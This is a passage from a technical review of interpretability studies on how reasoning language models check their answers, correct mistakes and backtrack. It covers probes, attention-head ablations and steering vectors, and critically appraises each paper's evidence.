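That led the researchers to examine the attention heads, the parts of each layer that copy information from earlier tokens. A model has to attend to the target to check an attempt against it, so they selected the heads that gave the target at least 10% of their attention when the model reached a correct solution. Only 33 of the 576 heads did. Nearly all of them were in the first 22 of the 36 layers, while the "success" words appeared mainly in the second half. This is consistent with the heads copying information about the target first, and later weights using it to mark a matching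 attempt as correct.

To test this sequence, they took 300 puzzles that the model had solved and switched off heads each time the model was due to judge an attempt. With the 33 heads off, it almost always rejected its correct solution and kept searching. The researchers then ranked the heads by how strongly their output weights would activate the "solved" vectors and removed them one at a time. Removing three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to disable verification and reduced the activity of most of the "solved" vectors to nearly zero.

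This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the model's verdict changed when the researchers removed the parts they had identified. The exact number of heads, three, is less meaningful, because other ways of ranking the heads gave other small sets that also worked. Lee, Sun and colleagues say they have found a necessary component, not the whole circuit. All 300 tests also started from a correct solution, so a model that can no longer access the target may just default to "not", which is the right verdict for most attempts.

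The mechanism is unusually easy to find in this task because the target is in the prompt, the check only compares two numbers, and the fixed format shows where the check happens. A model checking a proof or a word problem usually has no right answer in the text to compare against, so it has to recalculate or draw on what it learned in training. Lee, Sun and colleagues can only speculate about where that happens.

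They repeated the test on a general reasoning model, the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, but again on Countdown and with five worked examples in the prompt to impose the same format. Of its 1,920 heads, 552 met a looser threshold for looking at the target, and the smallest set they report as working contained 351. Even then, the model mostly recovered. For example, it marked a correct attempt as wrong and then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." The larger model apparently has other ways of making the same comparison, including writing the check out again.

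### Errors that the model corrects without comment

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal of error as models solved ordinary mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a solution with an arithmetic slip, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and the reasoning model continued from there. The researchers then compared the conclusion of the model's trace with the final answer it gave afterwards. In one problem, the slip led the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen to conclude in its trace that the answer was $20, but it gave the correct final answer of $18.

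Three distilled models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters often gave the right final answer after a trace that ended wrong. This happened in 55 to 78% of the altered GSM8K problems and 41 to 59% of the altered MATH-500 problems. These models corrected the slip within the trace in less than 6% of the GSM8K problems. Qwen3-4B did so more often, correcting 43% of the GSM8K slips and 82% of the MATH-500 slips in the trace. It corrected another 20% and 11%, respectively, only in the final answer.

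Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and argue that the model detects the mistake without writing that it has. They used new problems to rule out memorized answers. They also hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, so that it couldn't ignore the trace and solve the problem from scratch, and the pattern persisted. A simpler explanation is still possible. The final answer usually repeats the solution, and a model that reaches 3 + 4 a second time will normally write 7, whether or not it detected that it had written 6 before.

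Recovery is also much rarer when the mistake is the model's own. On unaltered GSM8K problems, the 8-billion-parameter model ended 17.5% of its traces with a wrong conclusion and then gave a right answer in about one in nine of those cases. Recovery was rarer still for the other models and for MATH-500. An inserted slip stands out because the model would hardly ever make it, whereas a mistake that comes from the model's own misunderstanding is likely to recur in the final answer.

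To find a direction, the researchers ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions twice, once with a correct trace and once with an inserted slip that the model recovered from, so both final answers were right. Their critique vector is the mean activation over the final answers that followed a slip, minus the mean over those that followed a correct trace. When converted into words, the vector promotes "Nope", "wrongly" and "Actually" in Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and "however" in the 32-billion-parameter model. These words fit a signal of conflict, but the two sets of runs also differ in that only the runs with a slip have a wrong conclusion before the final answer.

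Steering with the vector affects how well a model finds mistakes. At full strength, it raised the share of errors found in written solutions by about 5% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics. On the altered GSM8K problems, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's final accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it reduced accuracy to just above 50%. However, adding the vector also made Qwen3-4B report more errors in solutions that had none. Part of the effect may therefore be a lower threshold for reporting errors, which would be an advantage on benchmarks where every trace contains a mistake.

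On unaltered benchmarks, where most traces are sound, the vector had a much smaller effect. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding it raised accuracy in seven of 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two. The largest gain on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9% for Qwen3-4B, is hard to interpret because another experiment in the same paper reports about 96% for this model on GSM8K without steering.

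### Answers that can be read before the trace ends

A model may also settle on an answer long before it writes one down. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using probes that predict which of four options the model will finally choose, right or wrong. A probe applied to a single token did little better than chance. The successful probe used learned weights to average over all the tokens so far.

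The probe was compared with two other methods at each point in the trace. One cut the trace short and made the model choose an option immediately. The other had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace so far and judge whether the model had indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall of facts, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, long before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's results started near chance with all three methods and improved together. In GPT-OSS, the gap between the probe and Gemini's reading of the text shrank on the harder questions but didn't disappear.

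Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it has already settled on. Forced answering supports this claim, because it relies on the model's own computation rather than an outside probe. But an early favourite can still be wrong. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer for an older version of the language, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 the model considered the newer version and switched its answer. A rule that stopped the reasoning at 90% confidence would have kept the first answer.

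On average, stopping early lowers accuracy only slightly. On MMLU-Redux, with a threshold of 95%, it cut DeepSeek-R1's token use by 68% and kept 97% of its accuracy. At that rate, a model that was right 90% of the time would be right about 87% of the time and make over a quarter more errors.

This study also comes closest to showing whether rechecking follows the model's internal state. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations occurred in 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. According to the abstract, such moments occur almost exclusively where the probe shows large shifts, but a ratio of about two to one is too small to support that claim. The confident traces probably also came from easier questions. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations were twice as common just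 after a shift in the probe on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, they tended to come before the shift.

### Can a probe find the step where a trace goes wrong?

For a model that needs to backtrack, the most useful signal would show where the mistake is. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes can locate the mistake. They generated 144,000 traces with each of two Qwen3 models. They then restarted the model from about every second step of each wrong trace, usually eight times per step, and counted how often it reached the right answer. A trace counts as lost at the first step from which the success rate falls to 10% or less and never recovers. For example, if a model has a sound approach but makes a sign error and builds on it, the trace is lost at the step with the sign error.

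A probe was trained to predict whether final answers were right. It was counted as missing a wrong trace if, at the trace's last step, it still gave the trace at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Kind of wrong trace | Success when restarted | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | Almost none, even from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | Possible at first, almost none after that step | 71% | 81% |
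| Near miss | Still possible at every point tested | 49% | 47% |

High miss rates are unsurprising, because most of the traces were right and a calibrated probe will lean that way. The differences between the rows are more informative. The probe does worst on traces that can no longer recover, where the model most needs to go back. This may be because the probe measures how settled the model is. In a near miss the model is still undecided, while a trace that has gone firmly wrong may look much like one that is firmly right. Differences in length, difficulty and two other variables explain part of the gap between the last two rows, but 12.5 points remain at 8 billion parameters and 3.7 at 4 billion.

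Subhnil and colleagues also trained probes to find the lost step. They compared the probes with a rule that picks a step roughly three quarters of the way through the trace, based only on its length. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within two steps of the lost step, where each step was at least 400 tokens long. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best-suited probe was correct in 46.3% of cases and the length rule in 46.9%, and the probe scored lower in all ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave slightly better results than the rule in one of two versions. For the larger model, the one probe they tried scored 43%, against 50% for the rule.

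The result applies to these probes and may not apply to the hidden states themselves. The researchers trained a second probe on how often the restarts succeeded. It read the same layers but rated lost traces below near misses, reversing the first probe's order. The labels are also noisy, since eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. Restarts were limited to 4,096 tokens, so some traces may count as lost only because the model ran out of room to recover. Still, the contrast with Countdown is large. The target there was in the prompt, so a probe could detect at each attempt whether the model had succeeded.

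### Why reading a signal doesn't show that the model uses it

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, both higher when the answer is right, and later layers use only the first to determine whether the model writes "Wait". A probe trained on the second number would predict correctness well, but setting that number to zero would not change whether the model writes "Wait".

The Countdown experiments come closest to showing that a model uses an internal signal of whether an answer is right, since removing three attention heads changed the model's verdict. The critique vector is weaker evidence, because steering doesn't show what the model does without steering.

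In two studies, moving a model's hidden state towards "right" did not reliably improve its reasoning, which suggests that the models may not use the correctness signal that probes detect. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a version of Countdown in which it writes the word BACK whenever it returns to an earlier state. By the end of a trace, their probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94, but no direction they tried consistently improved the model's reasoning. Yuan and colleagues also saw little improvement from steering along their probe's direction, and they call the signal diagnostic, not causal.

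The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. If a model uses the signal to decide when to recheck, pushing its hidden state towards "right" would make it stop sooner without improving its arithmetic. In Lee, Sun and colleagues' examples, such a push changed the verdict on a failed attempt but not the attempt itself. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure of whether a model uses the signal this way. A better test is to push the hidden state and count how often the model backtracks.

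## Can adding or subtracting one direction change how often a model backtracks?

Venhoff and colleagues ran a similar test with a direction for backtracking instead of correctness. They found the direction with a difference of means and tested it on new tasks. All three distilled models they steered backtracked more often when the direction was added and less often when it was subtracted. It is less clear how large the effect was, or whether the models changed their answers more often.

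These results come from the June 2025 version, which uses 500 tasks and three models. An earlier workshop version by Venhoff and colleagues used 300 tasks and two models, and the later text still refers to "both" models in places.

### From labelled sentences to a direction

The three models were the distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters and the distilled Qwens with 1.5 and 14 billion. For each model, the researchers went through the same steps:

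1. The model answered all 500 tasks, always picking the most probable next token and stopping after 1,000 tokens at the latest.
2. GPT-4o labelled the sentences with the six categories described earlier.
3. For each backtracking passage, the researchers recorded the hidden states at the token just before it and at the passage's own tokens, up to a limit of ten. They included the token before the passage because the model makes the switch to backtracking there.
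4. They averaged these states over all backtracking passages and subtracted the average over all tokens in the dataset.
5. They rescaled the result to the length of the overall average state.
6. They repeated this at every layer and used attribution patching to choose one layer for steering.

Steps 4 and 5 come down to two lines:

u = m₊ − m

v = u · ‖m‖ / ‖u‖

Here m₊ is the average state for backtracking, m is the overall average, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

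As an invented example, suppose each hidden state has just two numbers, and the model is backtracking at the points (4, 3) and (6, 2) and doing something else at (1, 5) and (1, 6). The backtracking average m₊ is (5, 2.5) and the overall average m is (3, 4), so u = m₊ − m = (2, −1.5). The length of u is 2.5 and the length of m is 5, so rescaling u to the length of m doubles it, giving v = (4, −3).

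Venhoff and colleagues subtract the average of all the states rather than the average of the non-backtracking states, but this makes little difference. The other two points average (1, 5.5), and subtracting that from m₊ gives (4, −3), which points the same way as u. In general, if a share p of the states comes from backtracking, u is this difference multiplied by 1 − p.

We can now steer a fifth state, (2, 5), with h′ = h + a·v. The last column shows each new state's position along the direction of v. The two backtracking points are at 1.4 and 3.6 on that scale, and the other two are at −2.2 and −2.8.

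| a | New state | Position along v |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 8) | −6.4 |
| −0.5 | (0, 6.5) | −3.9 |
| 0 | (2, 5) | −1.4 |
| 0.5 | (4, 3.5) | 1.1 |
| 1 | (6, 2) | 3.6 |

A positive a moves the state in among the backtracking points, and a negative a moves it away from them. At a = −1, the state is far outside the range of all four points. Steering can also give a real model hidden states that it would never produce by itself, and its output may then change in ways unrelated to backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues mention no further scaling of v, so the vector they add or subtract seems to be as long as an average hidden state, which is a large change.

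### Choosing a layer by attribution patching

Each layer gives a different v, and steering at every layer in turn would be slow. Activation patching is the direct way to find a layer that matters. Researchers change the hidden state at one place, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the next-token prediction changes. They need a new run for every layer and every passage.

Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. One pass forwards and one pass backwards through the model give the slope of the output measure at every layer, which means how fast the measure would change if each number in the hidden state changed a little. Multiplying the slopes by the planned change then gives the estimated effect:

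ΔL ≈ v · (slope of L at the unchanged state)

Suppose L rises by 0.02 for each unit added to the first number and falls by 0.01 for each unit added to the second. For v = (4, −3), the estimate is 4 × 0.02 + (−3) × (−0.01) = 0.11. Venhoff and colleagues calculated this kind of estimate just before each labelled passage and averaged the absolute values over the 500 traces.

The method has two weaknesses here. First, an estimate from slopes is accurate for small changes but may not be for one as large as v, which is as long as the average hidden state. Second, L is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If L compared the model's unchanged prediction with itself, it would be at its minimum, where the slope is zero, so the estimate would be zero at every layer. The published values are well above zero, so the researchers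 presumably compared the prediction with something else, but their formulas don't show what.

The absolute value also removes the sign of the change, so a high score means that v would have a large effect on the next token at that layer, whether or not it would make the model backtrack. The scores are therefore useful only for picking a layer, and testing whether v controls backtracking requires steering.

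The scores peaked in the middle layers for every behaviour. The Llama model also had high scores in its first layers, but Venhoff and colleagues excluded those layers because their vectors closely resembled the model's representations of individual tokens. A vector from such a layer might represent only particular words.

### What steering did

The researchers then gave each model 50 new tasks and had GPT-4o label the responses again.

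| Distilled model | Layer steered | Share of the model's depth | Adding v | Subtracting v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 12 | 38% | More backtracking | Less backtracking |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 17 | 61% | More backtracking | Less backtracking |
| Qwen, 14B | 29 | 60% | More backtracking | Less backtracking |

They built vectors the same way for uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge, and report that they could control these behaviours too. Their full printed example is for adding knowledge. When asked for the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen normally starts from the 52 cards and 13 hearts. With the vector added, it also names the four suits and works out that the deck has 39 cards that are not hearts.

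Adding and subtracting the direction have opposite effects, which is good evidence that it influences backtracking. Venhoff and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector of the same length, and adding one might also disturb a model enough to make it start over. But a disturbance of that kind would probably not explain why subtracting the direction makes backtracking rarer.

The paper reports the size of the effect only in a bar chart without numbers, so it's hard to compare with later work. The counts behind the chart must also be small. In the paper's comparison of distilled and ordinary models, backtracking made up 4% of the distilled models' sentences and 1% of the ordinary models'. At 27.6 sentences per response, 50 unsteered responses contain about 1,380 sentences. About 55 of those are backtracking, and subtracting the vector can remove only those 55. If GPT-4o also mislabels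 1% of the other sentences as backtracking, the measured share would stay near 1% even if steering removed every real case.

The limit of 1,000 tokens is a bigger problem, because much of a reasoning model's rechecking comes after it has proposed an answer. On MATH-500 problems, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen writes almost 5,000 tokens on average, so the first 1,000 would cover only about a fifth of its response. Responses to many of the tasks from Claude 3.5 Sonnet are probably shorter, but the test still mainly covers changes of approach early in a trace and may miss the repeated checks at the end.

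All three models were trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been trained independently. The test also measured only how often GPT-4o labelled text as backtracking, not whether the extra backtracking changed the answer.

### What else is in the average

A difference of means contains every difference between the two sets of states, including unintended ones. One way to look for these is to compare the vectors for different behaviours by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

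The backtracking and uncertainty vectors have a similarity of 0.68 in the Llama model and 0.78 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, so pushing a state one unit towards backtracking also pushes it about 0.7 to 0.8 units towards uncertainty. Venhoff and colleagues call their vectors largely orthogonal, or close to right angles, but that describes this pair poorly. They argue that steering shows the two to be different mechanisms. However, their chart shows only how each vector affects its own behaviour. To test this, they would need to check whether the backtracking vector also makes the model express more uncertainty.

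The similarity between backtracking and deduction is more surprising, at 0.56 and 0.70, since deduction is ordinary forward reasoning. All ten pairs of vectors compared have a positive similarity in both models. Deviations from an average have to cancel out, so if the vectors came from whole passages, some of them should point away from each other. The likely explanation is that the vectors come only from the first few tokens of each passage, while the average subtracted from them covers all tokens. Each vector would then contain a shared part that represents the start of a new passage.

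The backtracking vector probably also encodes the word "Wait", because so many of the passages averaged to compute it begin with that word. Some of the backtracking that GPT-4o counts after steering may therefore be just the word "Wait", without any reconsideration.

### The same full stop with and without a "wait"

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, removed the influence of the current word by comparing hidden states at identical tokens. A model usually writes "wait" after the end of a sentence, so the token before it is often a full stop. They averaged the hidden states at the tokens just before reflection, then averaged those at the same kind of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. They call the difference between the two averages the self-reflection vector.

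If a trace contains "So the side is 12. Wait, …" and elsewhere "The triangle has three sides. Its area is …", the comparison is between the model's internal states at the two full stops. The first full stop comes before "Wait", so the representation of that word can't enter the average. The two states can still differ because of what the model is about to write and what came before.

Zhu and colleagues searched only for "wait" because it made up 97.2% of the reflection words they found in the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. They had counted only "wait" and phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", so the 97.2% excludes reflections that open with "but", "hmm" or no marker word.

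They also steer differently from Venhoff and colleagues:

h′ = h + α · (h · v) · v

Here h · v is the same kind of product as in a probe, and α sets the strength of the push. The formula stretches or shrinks the part of the state that already lies along v, so both the size and the direction of the push can differ from one state to another.

With v = (4, −3) from the example above and α = 0.03, the state (4, 3) has h · v = 7, so adding 0.21 times v moves it to (4.84, 2.37), further towards backtracking. The state (2, 5) has h · v = −7, so the same α moves it further away, to (1.16, 5.63). A positive α therefore raises reflection only where h · v is positive. A negative α shrinks the part of the state along v. At α = −0.04 that part is gone, which is equivalent to ablation, and below −0.04 its sign reverses.

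Zhu and colleagues don't discuss where states in the real models lie relative to zero, which determines whether h · v is often negative. But their models wrote more when α was positive, which suggests that h · v was positive at most of the tokens that affected output length.

### More text and better scores

Zhu and colleagues tested five models on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. They chose α on 10% of the data and reported results on the rest. For the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, steering worked best at layer 14 of 28. Steering at early layers had little effect, and steering at late layers often lowered accuracy. The table shows results for both distilled Qwen models.

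| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, reflection raised | Accuracy, reflection lowered | Length, raised | Length, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.1% | 87.4% | 83.2% | +99% | −22% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 33.5% | 27.3% | +33% | −15% |
| 1.5B, GPQA Diamond | 14.0% | 18.9% | 13.8% | +76% | −11% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.7% | 93.5% | 91.2% | +150% | −32% |
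| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.8% | 58.2% | 52.9% | +25% | −27% |
| 7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.1% | 34.6% | 26.5% | +76% | −16% |

Raising the strength made responses longer and more accurate in all six rows, and lowering it made them shorter and slightly less accurate. The best-known reduction, about 32%, is for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, where the average response fell from 3,585 to 2,439 tokens. Zhu and colleagues also write that the reduction often exceeds 50%, but no reduction in their table comes close to that. Later methods cut more, and Huang et al. (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, report reductions of up to 71% on distilled models.

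The headline accuracy gain of up to 12% comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model and rose from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained more, rising from 44.0% to 57.7%. Elsewhere in the text, Zhu and colleagues attribute a 12% gain to the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, but their table shows a gain of 3.3 points on the same benchmark. The two distilled models gained between 0.8 and 7.5 points.

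The larger gains in ordinary models may have little to do with reflection. On AIME, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 544 tokens per problem and solved almost none. With the vector added, it wrote 2,525 tokens per problem and solved 6.1%. Anything that made the model write out a full solution could have helped in the same way.

Some of the distilled models' gains should also be treated with caution. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, but the smaller distilled model scored 14.0% without steering. Many of its responses must have lacked an answer that could be scored, and steering may have raised the score partly by making scorable answers more common. The 10% of AIME data used to choose α is only three problems, and the larger model's gain of 2.4 points on AIME is less than one problem.

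In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, steering also gave higher accuracy than budget forcing, which appends "wait" when the model is about to stop. Zhu and colleagues tuned the strength and layer for steering, which gave it an advantage. But the comparison fits the idea that changing a model's own tendency to recheck helps more than inserting a word where it would otherwise stop.

Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and length after steering but not the number of reflections, which is the most serious gap in their evidence on how often a model backtracks. A response that doubles in length may contain twice as many checks, or the same number with longer steps between them. Compared with the vector from Venhoff and colleagues, theirs has been tested better for usefulness but less well for whether it controls the behaviour it is named after.

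### Longer traces and better answers can come apart

Experiments with sparse features show why length and accuracy are poor substitutes for a count of backtracks. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama. They scored each of its 65,536 features by how active it was around ten words typical of reasoning, rather than comparing two averages. They then read examples for the top 200 features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

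They then steered with one feature at a time. On AIME 2024, the 13.4-point gain in accuracy and the 18.5% increase in trace length came from different features, although the summary of the results lists such figures together. Steering with a feature for uncertainty raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7% and slightly shortened the responses, from 12,400 tokens to 12,000. Steering with a feature for reflection produced the longest responses, at 14,700 tokens, but raised accuracy to only 56.7%.

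On 30 problems, these gains amount to four and one more correct answers, so they are weak evidence of which feature is better. Still, steering can raise a model's score while shortening its output, or make it write much more with little change in score. A feature that represents reflection in the examples people read may also change something else when researchers amplify it to twice its usual maximum, as they did here.

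### A direction that carries over to medicine and Spanish

A direction that represents rechecking in general should also work on topics and in languages other than those it was extracted from. Zhu and colleagues tested this by extracting their vector from GPQA's science questions and applying it to MATH-500. It raised the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 86.4%, compared with 87.4% for a vector extracted from mathematics. Using the science vector to reduce reflection also worked, though less well in the 7-billion-parameter model, where it shortened outputs by 17%, compared with 32% for the mathematics vector.

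Hegde, in *Steering Self-Evaluation*, a 2025 workshop poster, went further. He averaged hidden states just before a model evaluates its own work, as in "Wait, let me double-check", and subtracted the average over responses without any self-evaluation. This is a direction for self-verification, whereas the one from Venhoff and colleagues is for a change of approach. He took it from mathematics problems in English and tried it on the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters:

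| Task | Self-evaluation, unsteered | Self-evaluation, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in English | 1% | 16% |
| Medicine | 60% | 74% |
| Mathematics in Spanish | 1% | 9% |

The direction also works outside English mathematics. In medicine, the rate rose by 14 points, almost as much as in mathematics, even though the model already evaluated its work in most cases there. The effect in Spanish was about half as large.

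Hegde's starting rate of 1% in mathematics is puzzling, because Zhu and colleagues found reflection words in almost 100% of this model's responses on MATH-500. He may have counted something much narrower or used much shorter responses, but the poster doesn't explain the measure or give sample sizes. A rise from 1% to 9% would be much less certain in a sample of 100 than in one of 1,000.

With steering, accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems rose from 78.6% to 79.8% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 81.2% to 82.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Even on the full set of 1,319 test problems, a rise of 1.2 points is only about 16 problems, roughly what chance could produce. In one problem that the steered model corrected, someone buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, after which its value rises by 150%. The unsteered model applied the increase to the total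 cost and got a profit of $65,000. The steered model wrote "Wait, does that mean...?", applied the increase to the purchase price and got the right answer, $70,000.

When Hegde subtracted the direction, the model sounded more certain and dropped phrases that expressed doubt. He doesn't report whether it also checked its work less, and a model could easily sound more certain while checking just as much.

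### Three contrasts, three directions

Venhoff and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Hegde all compute a vector by subtracting one average from another, but they average different states, so each vector contains different unwanted information.

| | States that show the behaviour | States subtracted | What else may be in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Just before and during a passage labelled as backtracking | All tokens | The start of a passage, the word "Wait", uncertainty |
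| Zhu and colleagues | The token just before "wait" | The same token with no reflection in the next 100 tokens | The stage of the trace, such as having just reached an answer |
| Hegde | Just before self-evaluation | Responses without self-evaluation | Differences between the problems, such as difficulty |

The comparison by Zhu and colleagues is the best controlled because it uses the same token, a full stop, in both cases. But a distilled model writes "wait" so often that a stretch of 100 tokens without it probably isn't typical of the trace. Many of these stretches may come from the start, where the model restates the problem, or from the final write-up. The vector could then partly separate the middle of a solution from its beginning and end. Choosing both full stops from the same stage of a trace, such as right after the model proposes an answer, could reduce this risk.

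Hegde's comparison is the most vulnerable to differences between problems. If the model evaluates its work mainly on hard problems, subtracting the average over other responses gives a direction that partly represents difficulty. Adding that direction might make the model treat an easy problem as a hard one. This could also increase checking, and the effect would carry over to medicine and Spanish.

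Two results count against the simplest explanation, that steering only makes one word more likely. Ward and colleagues made a distilled model backtrack with a direction taken from its base model, and that direction doesn't correspond to any marker words. Zhu and colleagues found that their vector was very different from the model's representation of the word "wait".

The three constructions may find the same direction, each mixed with different unrelated features, or a model may have separate directions for changing its approach and for checking its work. Researchers have used all three on the distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, so they could compute the vectors at one layer of that model and measure their cosine similarities. They would also need to steer with each vector at the same strength and count changes of approach and confirming checks separately. If a backtracking vector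 increased both equally, it would be better described as a reflection vector.

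## Does reasoning training create the mechanism or reuse an earlier one?

Ward and colleagues took their backtracking direction from a base model, which has had no training in reasoning, but it also works in a distilled model. This bears on whether reasoning training creates the mechanism for rechecking or uses one that mostly formed during pretraining.

If reasoning training creates the mechanism, the base model should hardly ever recheck, even when the text so far contains an obvious mistake. Steering the reasoning model along a direction computed from the base model's hidden states should also have no special effect. If training reuses an earlier mechanism, the base model should occasionally recheck in the right context, and steering the reasoning model along such a direction should change how often it backtracks. If the base model already has the whole mechanism, steering it along the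 same direction should make it backtrack too.

### Rechecking during pretraining

People often correct themselves in writing, so a model that learns to continue their text should pick up some of the habit. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, looks for it in 40 copies of the OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, saved at different stages of pretraining. Each copy had to continue from a question, a worked solution with a deliberate mistake, and the word "Wait,". One 7-billion-parameter copy from early in pretraining continued with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

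The copies recovered from at least one mistake in 231 of the 240 combinations of copy and problem set. This is a very low bar, because one right answer is enough and the set based on GSM8K has 9,070 items. A right answer also counted as reflection even if the model never mentioned a mistake. The trend with pretraining compute is more informative. As compute increased, accuracy rose, with an average correlation of 0.76 over the six problem sets, and the models more often stated that the earlier reasoning was wrong.

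A harder test used each model's own wrong solutions to questions that every copy of that size had got wrong. At least one recovery occurred in 154 of the 240 combinations. Models with more pretraining tended to admit errors more often (an average correlation of about 0.72), but the link between pretraining and right answers was much weaker (about 0.36). Using only questions that the models had always failed keeps the success rate low, which partly explains the gap. Still, finished reasoning models show a similar pattern, rechecking far more often than they correct anything.

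In these tests the researchers supplied the "Wait,". To see how much that mattered, they also tried no prompt at all and the much stronger "Wait, I made a mistake" on one mathematics set. The models sometimes recovered without any prompt, and the three results fit together closely:

accuracy after "Wait," = e · B + (1 − e) · A

Here e is the share of cases in which the model goes on to point out an error, B is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is how often it recovers without comment when it gets no prompt. With invented values of 0.4 for e, 60% for B and 20% for A, accuracy after "Wait," would be 36%. A model that responds to "Wait," by pointing out an error therefore does about as well as one that has been told about the error. Pretraining evidently teaches a model how to continue after a doubt has been written, but this doesn't show whether the model would raise the doubt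 itself.

### A base model continues a reasoning model's trace

Base models seldom reflect on their own. Zhu and colleagues gave the MATH-500 problems to Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a reflection word in 0.6% of its responses. Even that may overstate how often the model reflects. In the response they print, it heads a step "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences", which counts because "reconsider" is on their word list. It then answers 2, but the correct answer is 504.

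A base model may reflect rarely only because it rarely writes solutions that invite a recheck. To avoid this problem, Zhu and colleagues took traces by the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, cut them just before a reflection, and had the base model continue. In one trace, the distilled model writes that the tangent of an angle is 3/0, and then "Wait, division by zero?" Cutting the trace just before "Wait" would leave the base model with an input that ends in 3/0.

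In this set-up the base model reflected in 18.6% of cases, about 30 times as often as before. This suggests that base models already have the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the base model detects a need to recheck, because the borrowed text is in the distilled model's chatty, hesitant style, and a model trained to continue text tends to continue its style too. Zhu and colleagues report no rate for traces cut where the distilled model carried on without reflecting. If the base model wrote "wait" just as often there, style alone would explain the result.

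Zhu and colleagues may also have used the wrong base model. They treat Qwen2.5-1.5B as the base of the distilled model, but *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) pairs the distilled model with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had additional pretraining on mathematics. The two base models might reflect at different rates.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the base model's hidden states just before a "wait" with its states at the same kind of token elsewhere. Plotted in two dimensions, the two groups form separate clusters, much as they do in the distilled model, and the separation is clearer in later layers. They call this remarkable for a model that rarely reflects. It seems less remarkable given that a base model learns to predict the next token, so its later layers have to represent places where "wait" is likely differently from places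 where it is unlikely.

### A direction from the base model

Ward and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking earlier in the text, well before the "wait". They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and the model DeepSeek distilled from it:

1. The distilled model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the backtracking sentences in its traces.
2. The base model read the same traces. It didn't write anything, and the researchers only recorded its hidden states.
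3. They computed a difference of means from the states at layer 10 of 32, using the tokens 8 to 13 places before each backtracking sentence.
4. They computed a second direction in the same way from the distilled model's own states, and steered both models with both directions.

The tokens 8 to 13 places back are usually near the start of the previous sentence. Suppose a trace runs "Two sides are equal, so the triangle must have three equal angles. Wait, ...". The window covers roughly "sides are equal, so the", so it ends before the model writes the false claim. Ward and colleagues chose this window because directions from it steered the distilled model best, better than directions from the backtracking sentence itself.

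| Source of the direction | Effect on the distilled model | Effect on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Many more uses of "wait" and "hmm" | No backtracking |
| Distilled model | Many more, to a similar degree | No backtracking |

The first column of results matches what the reuse hypothesis predicts. The second shows that the base model lacks part of the mechanism, since steering it along the same direction doesn't make it backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that comes before backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it by backtracking.

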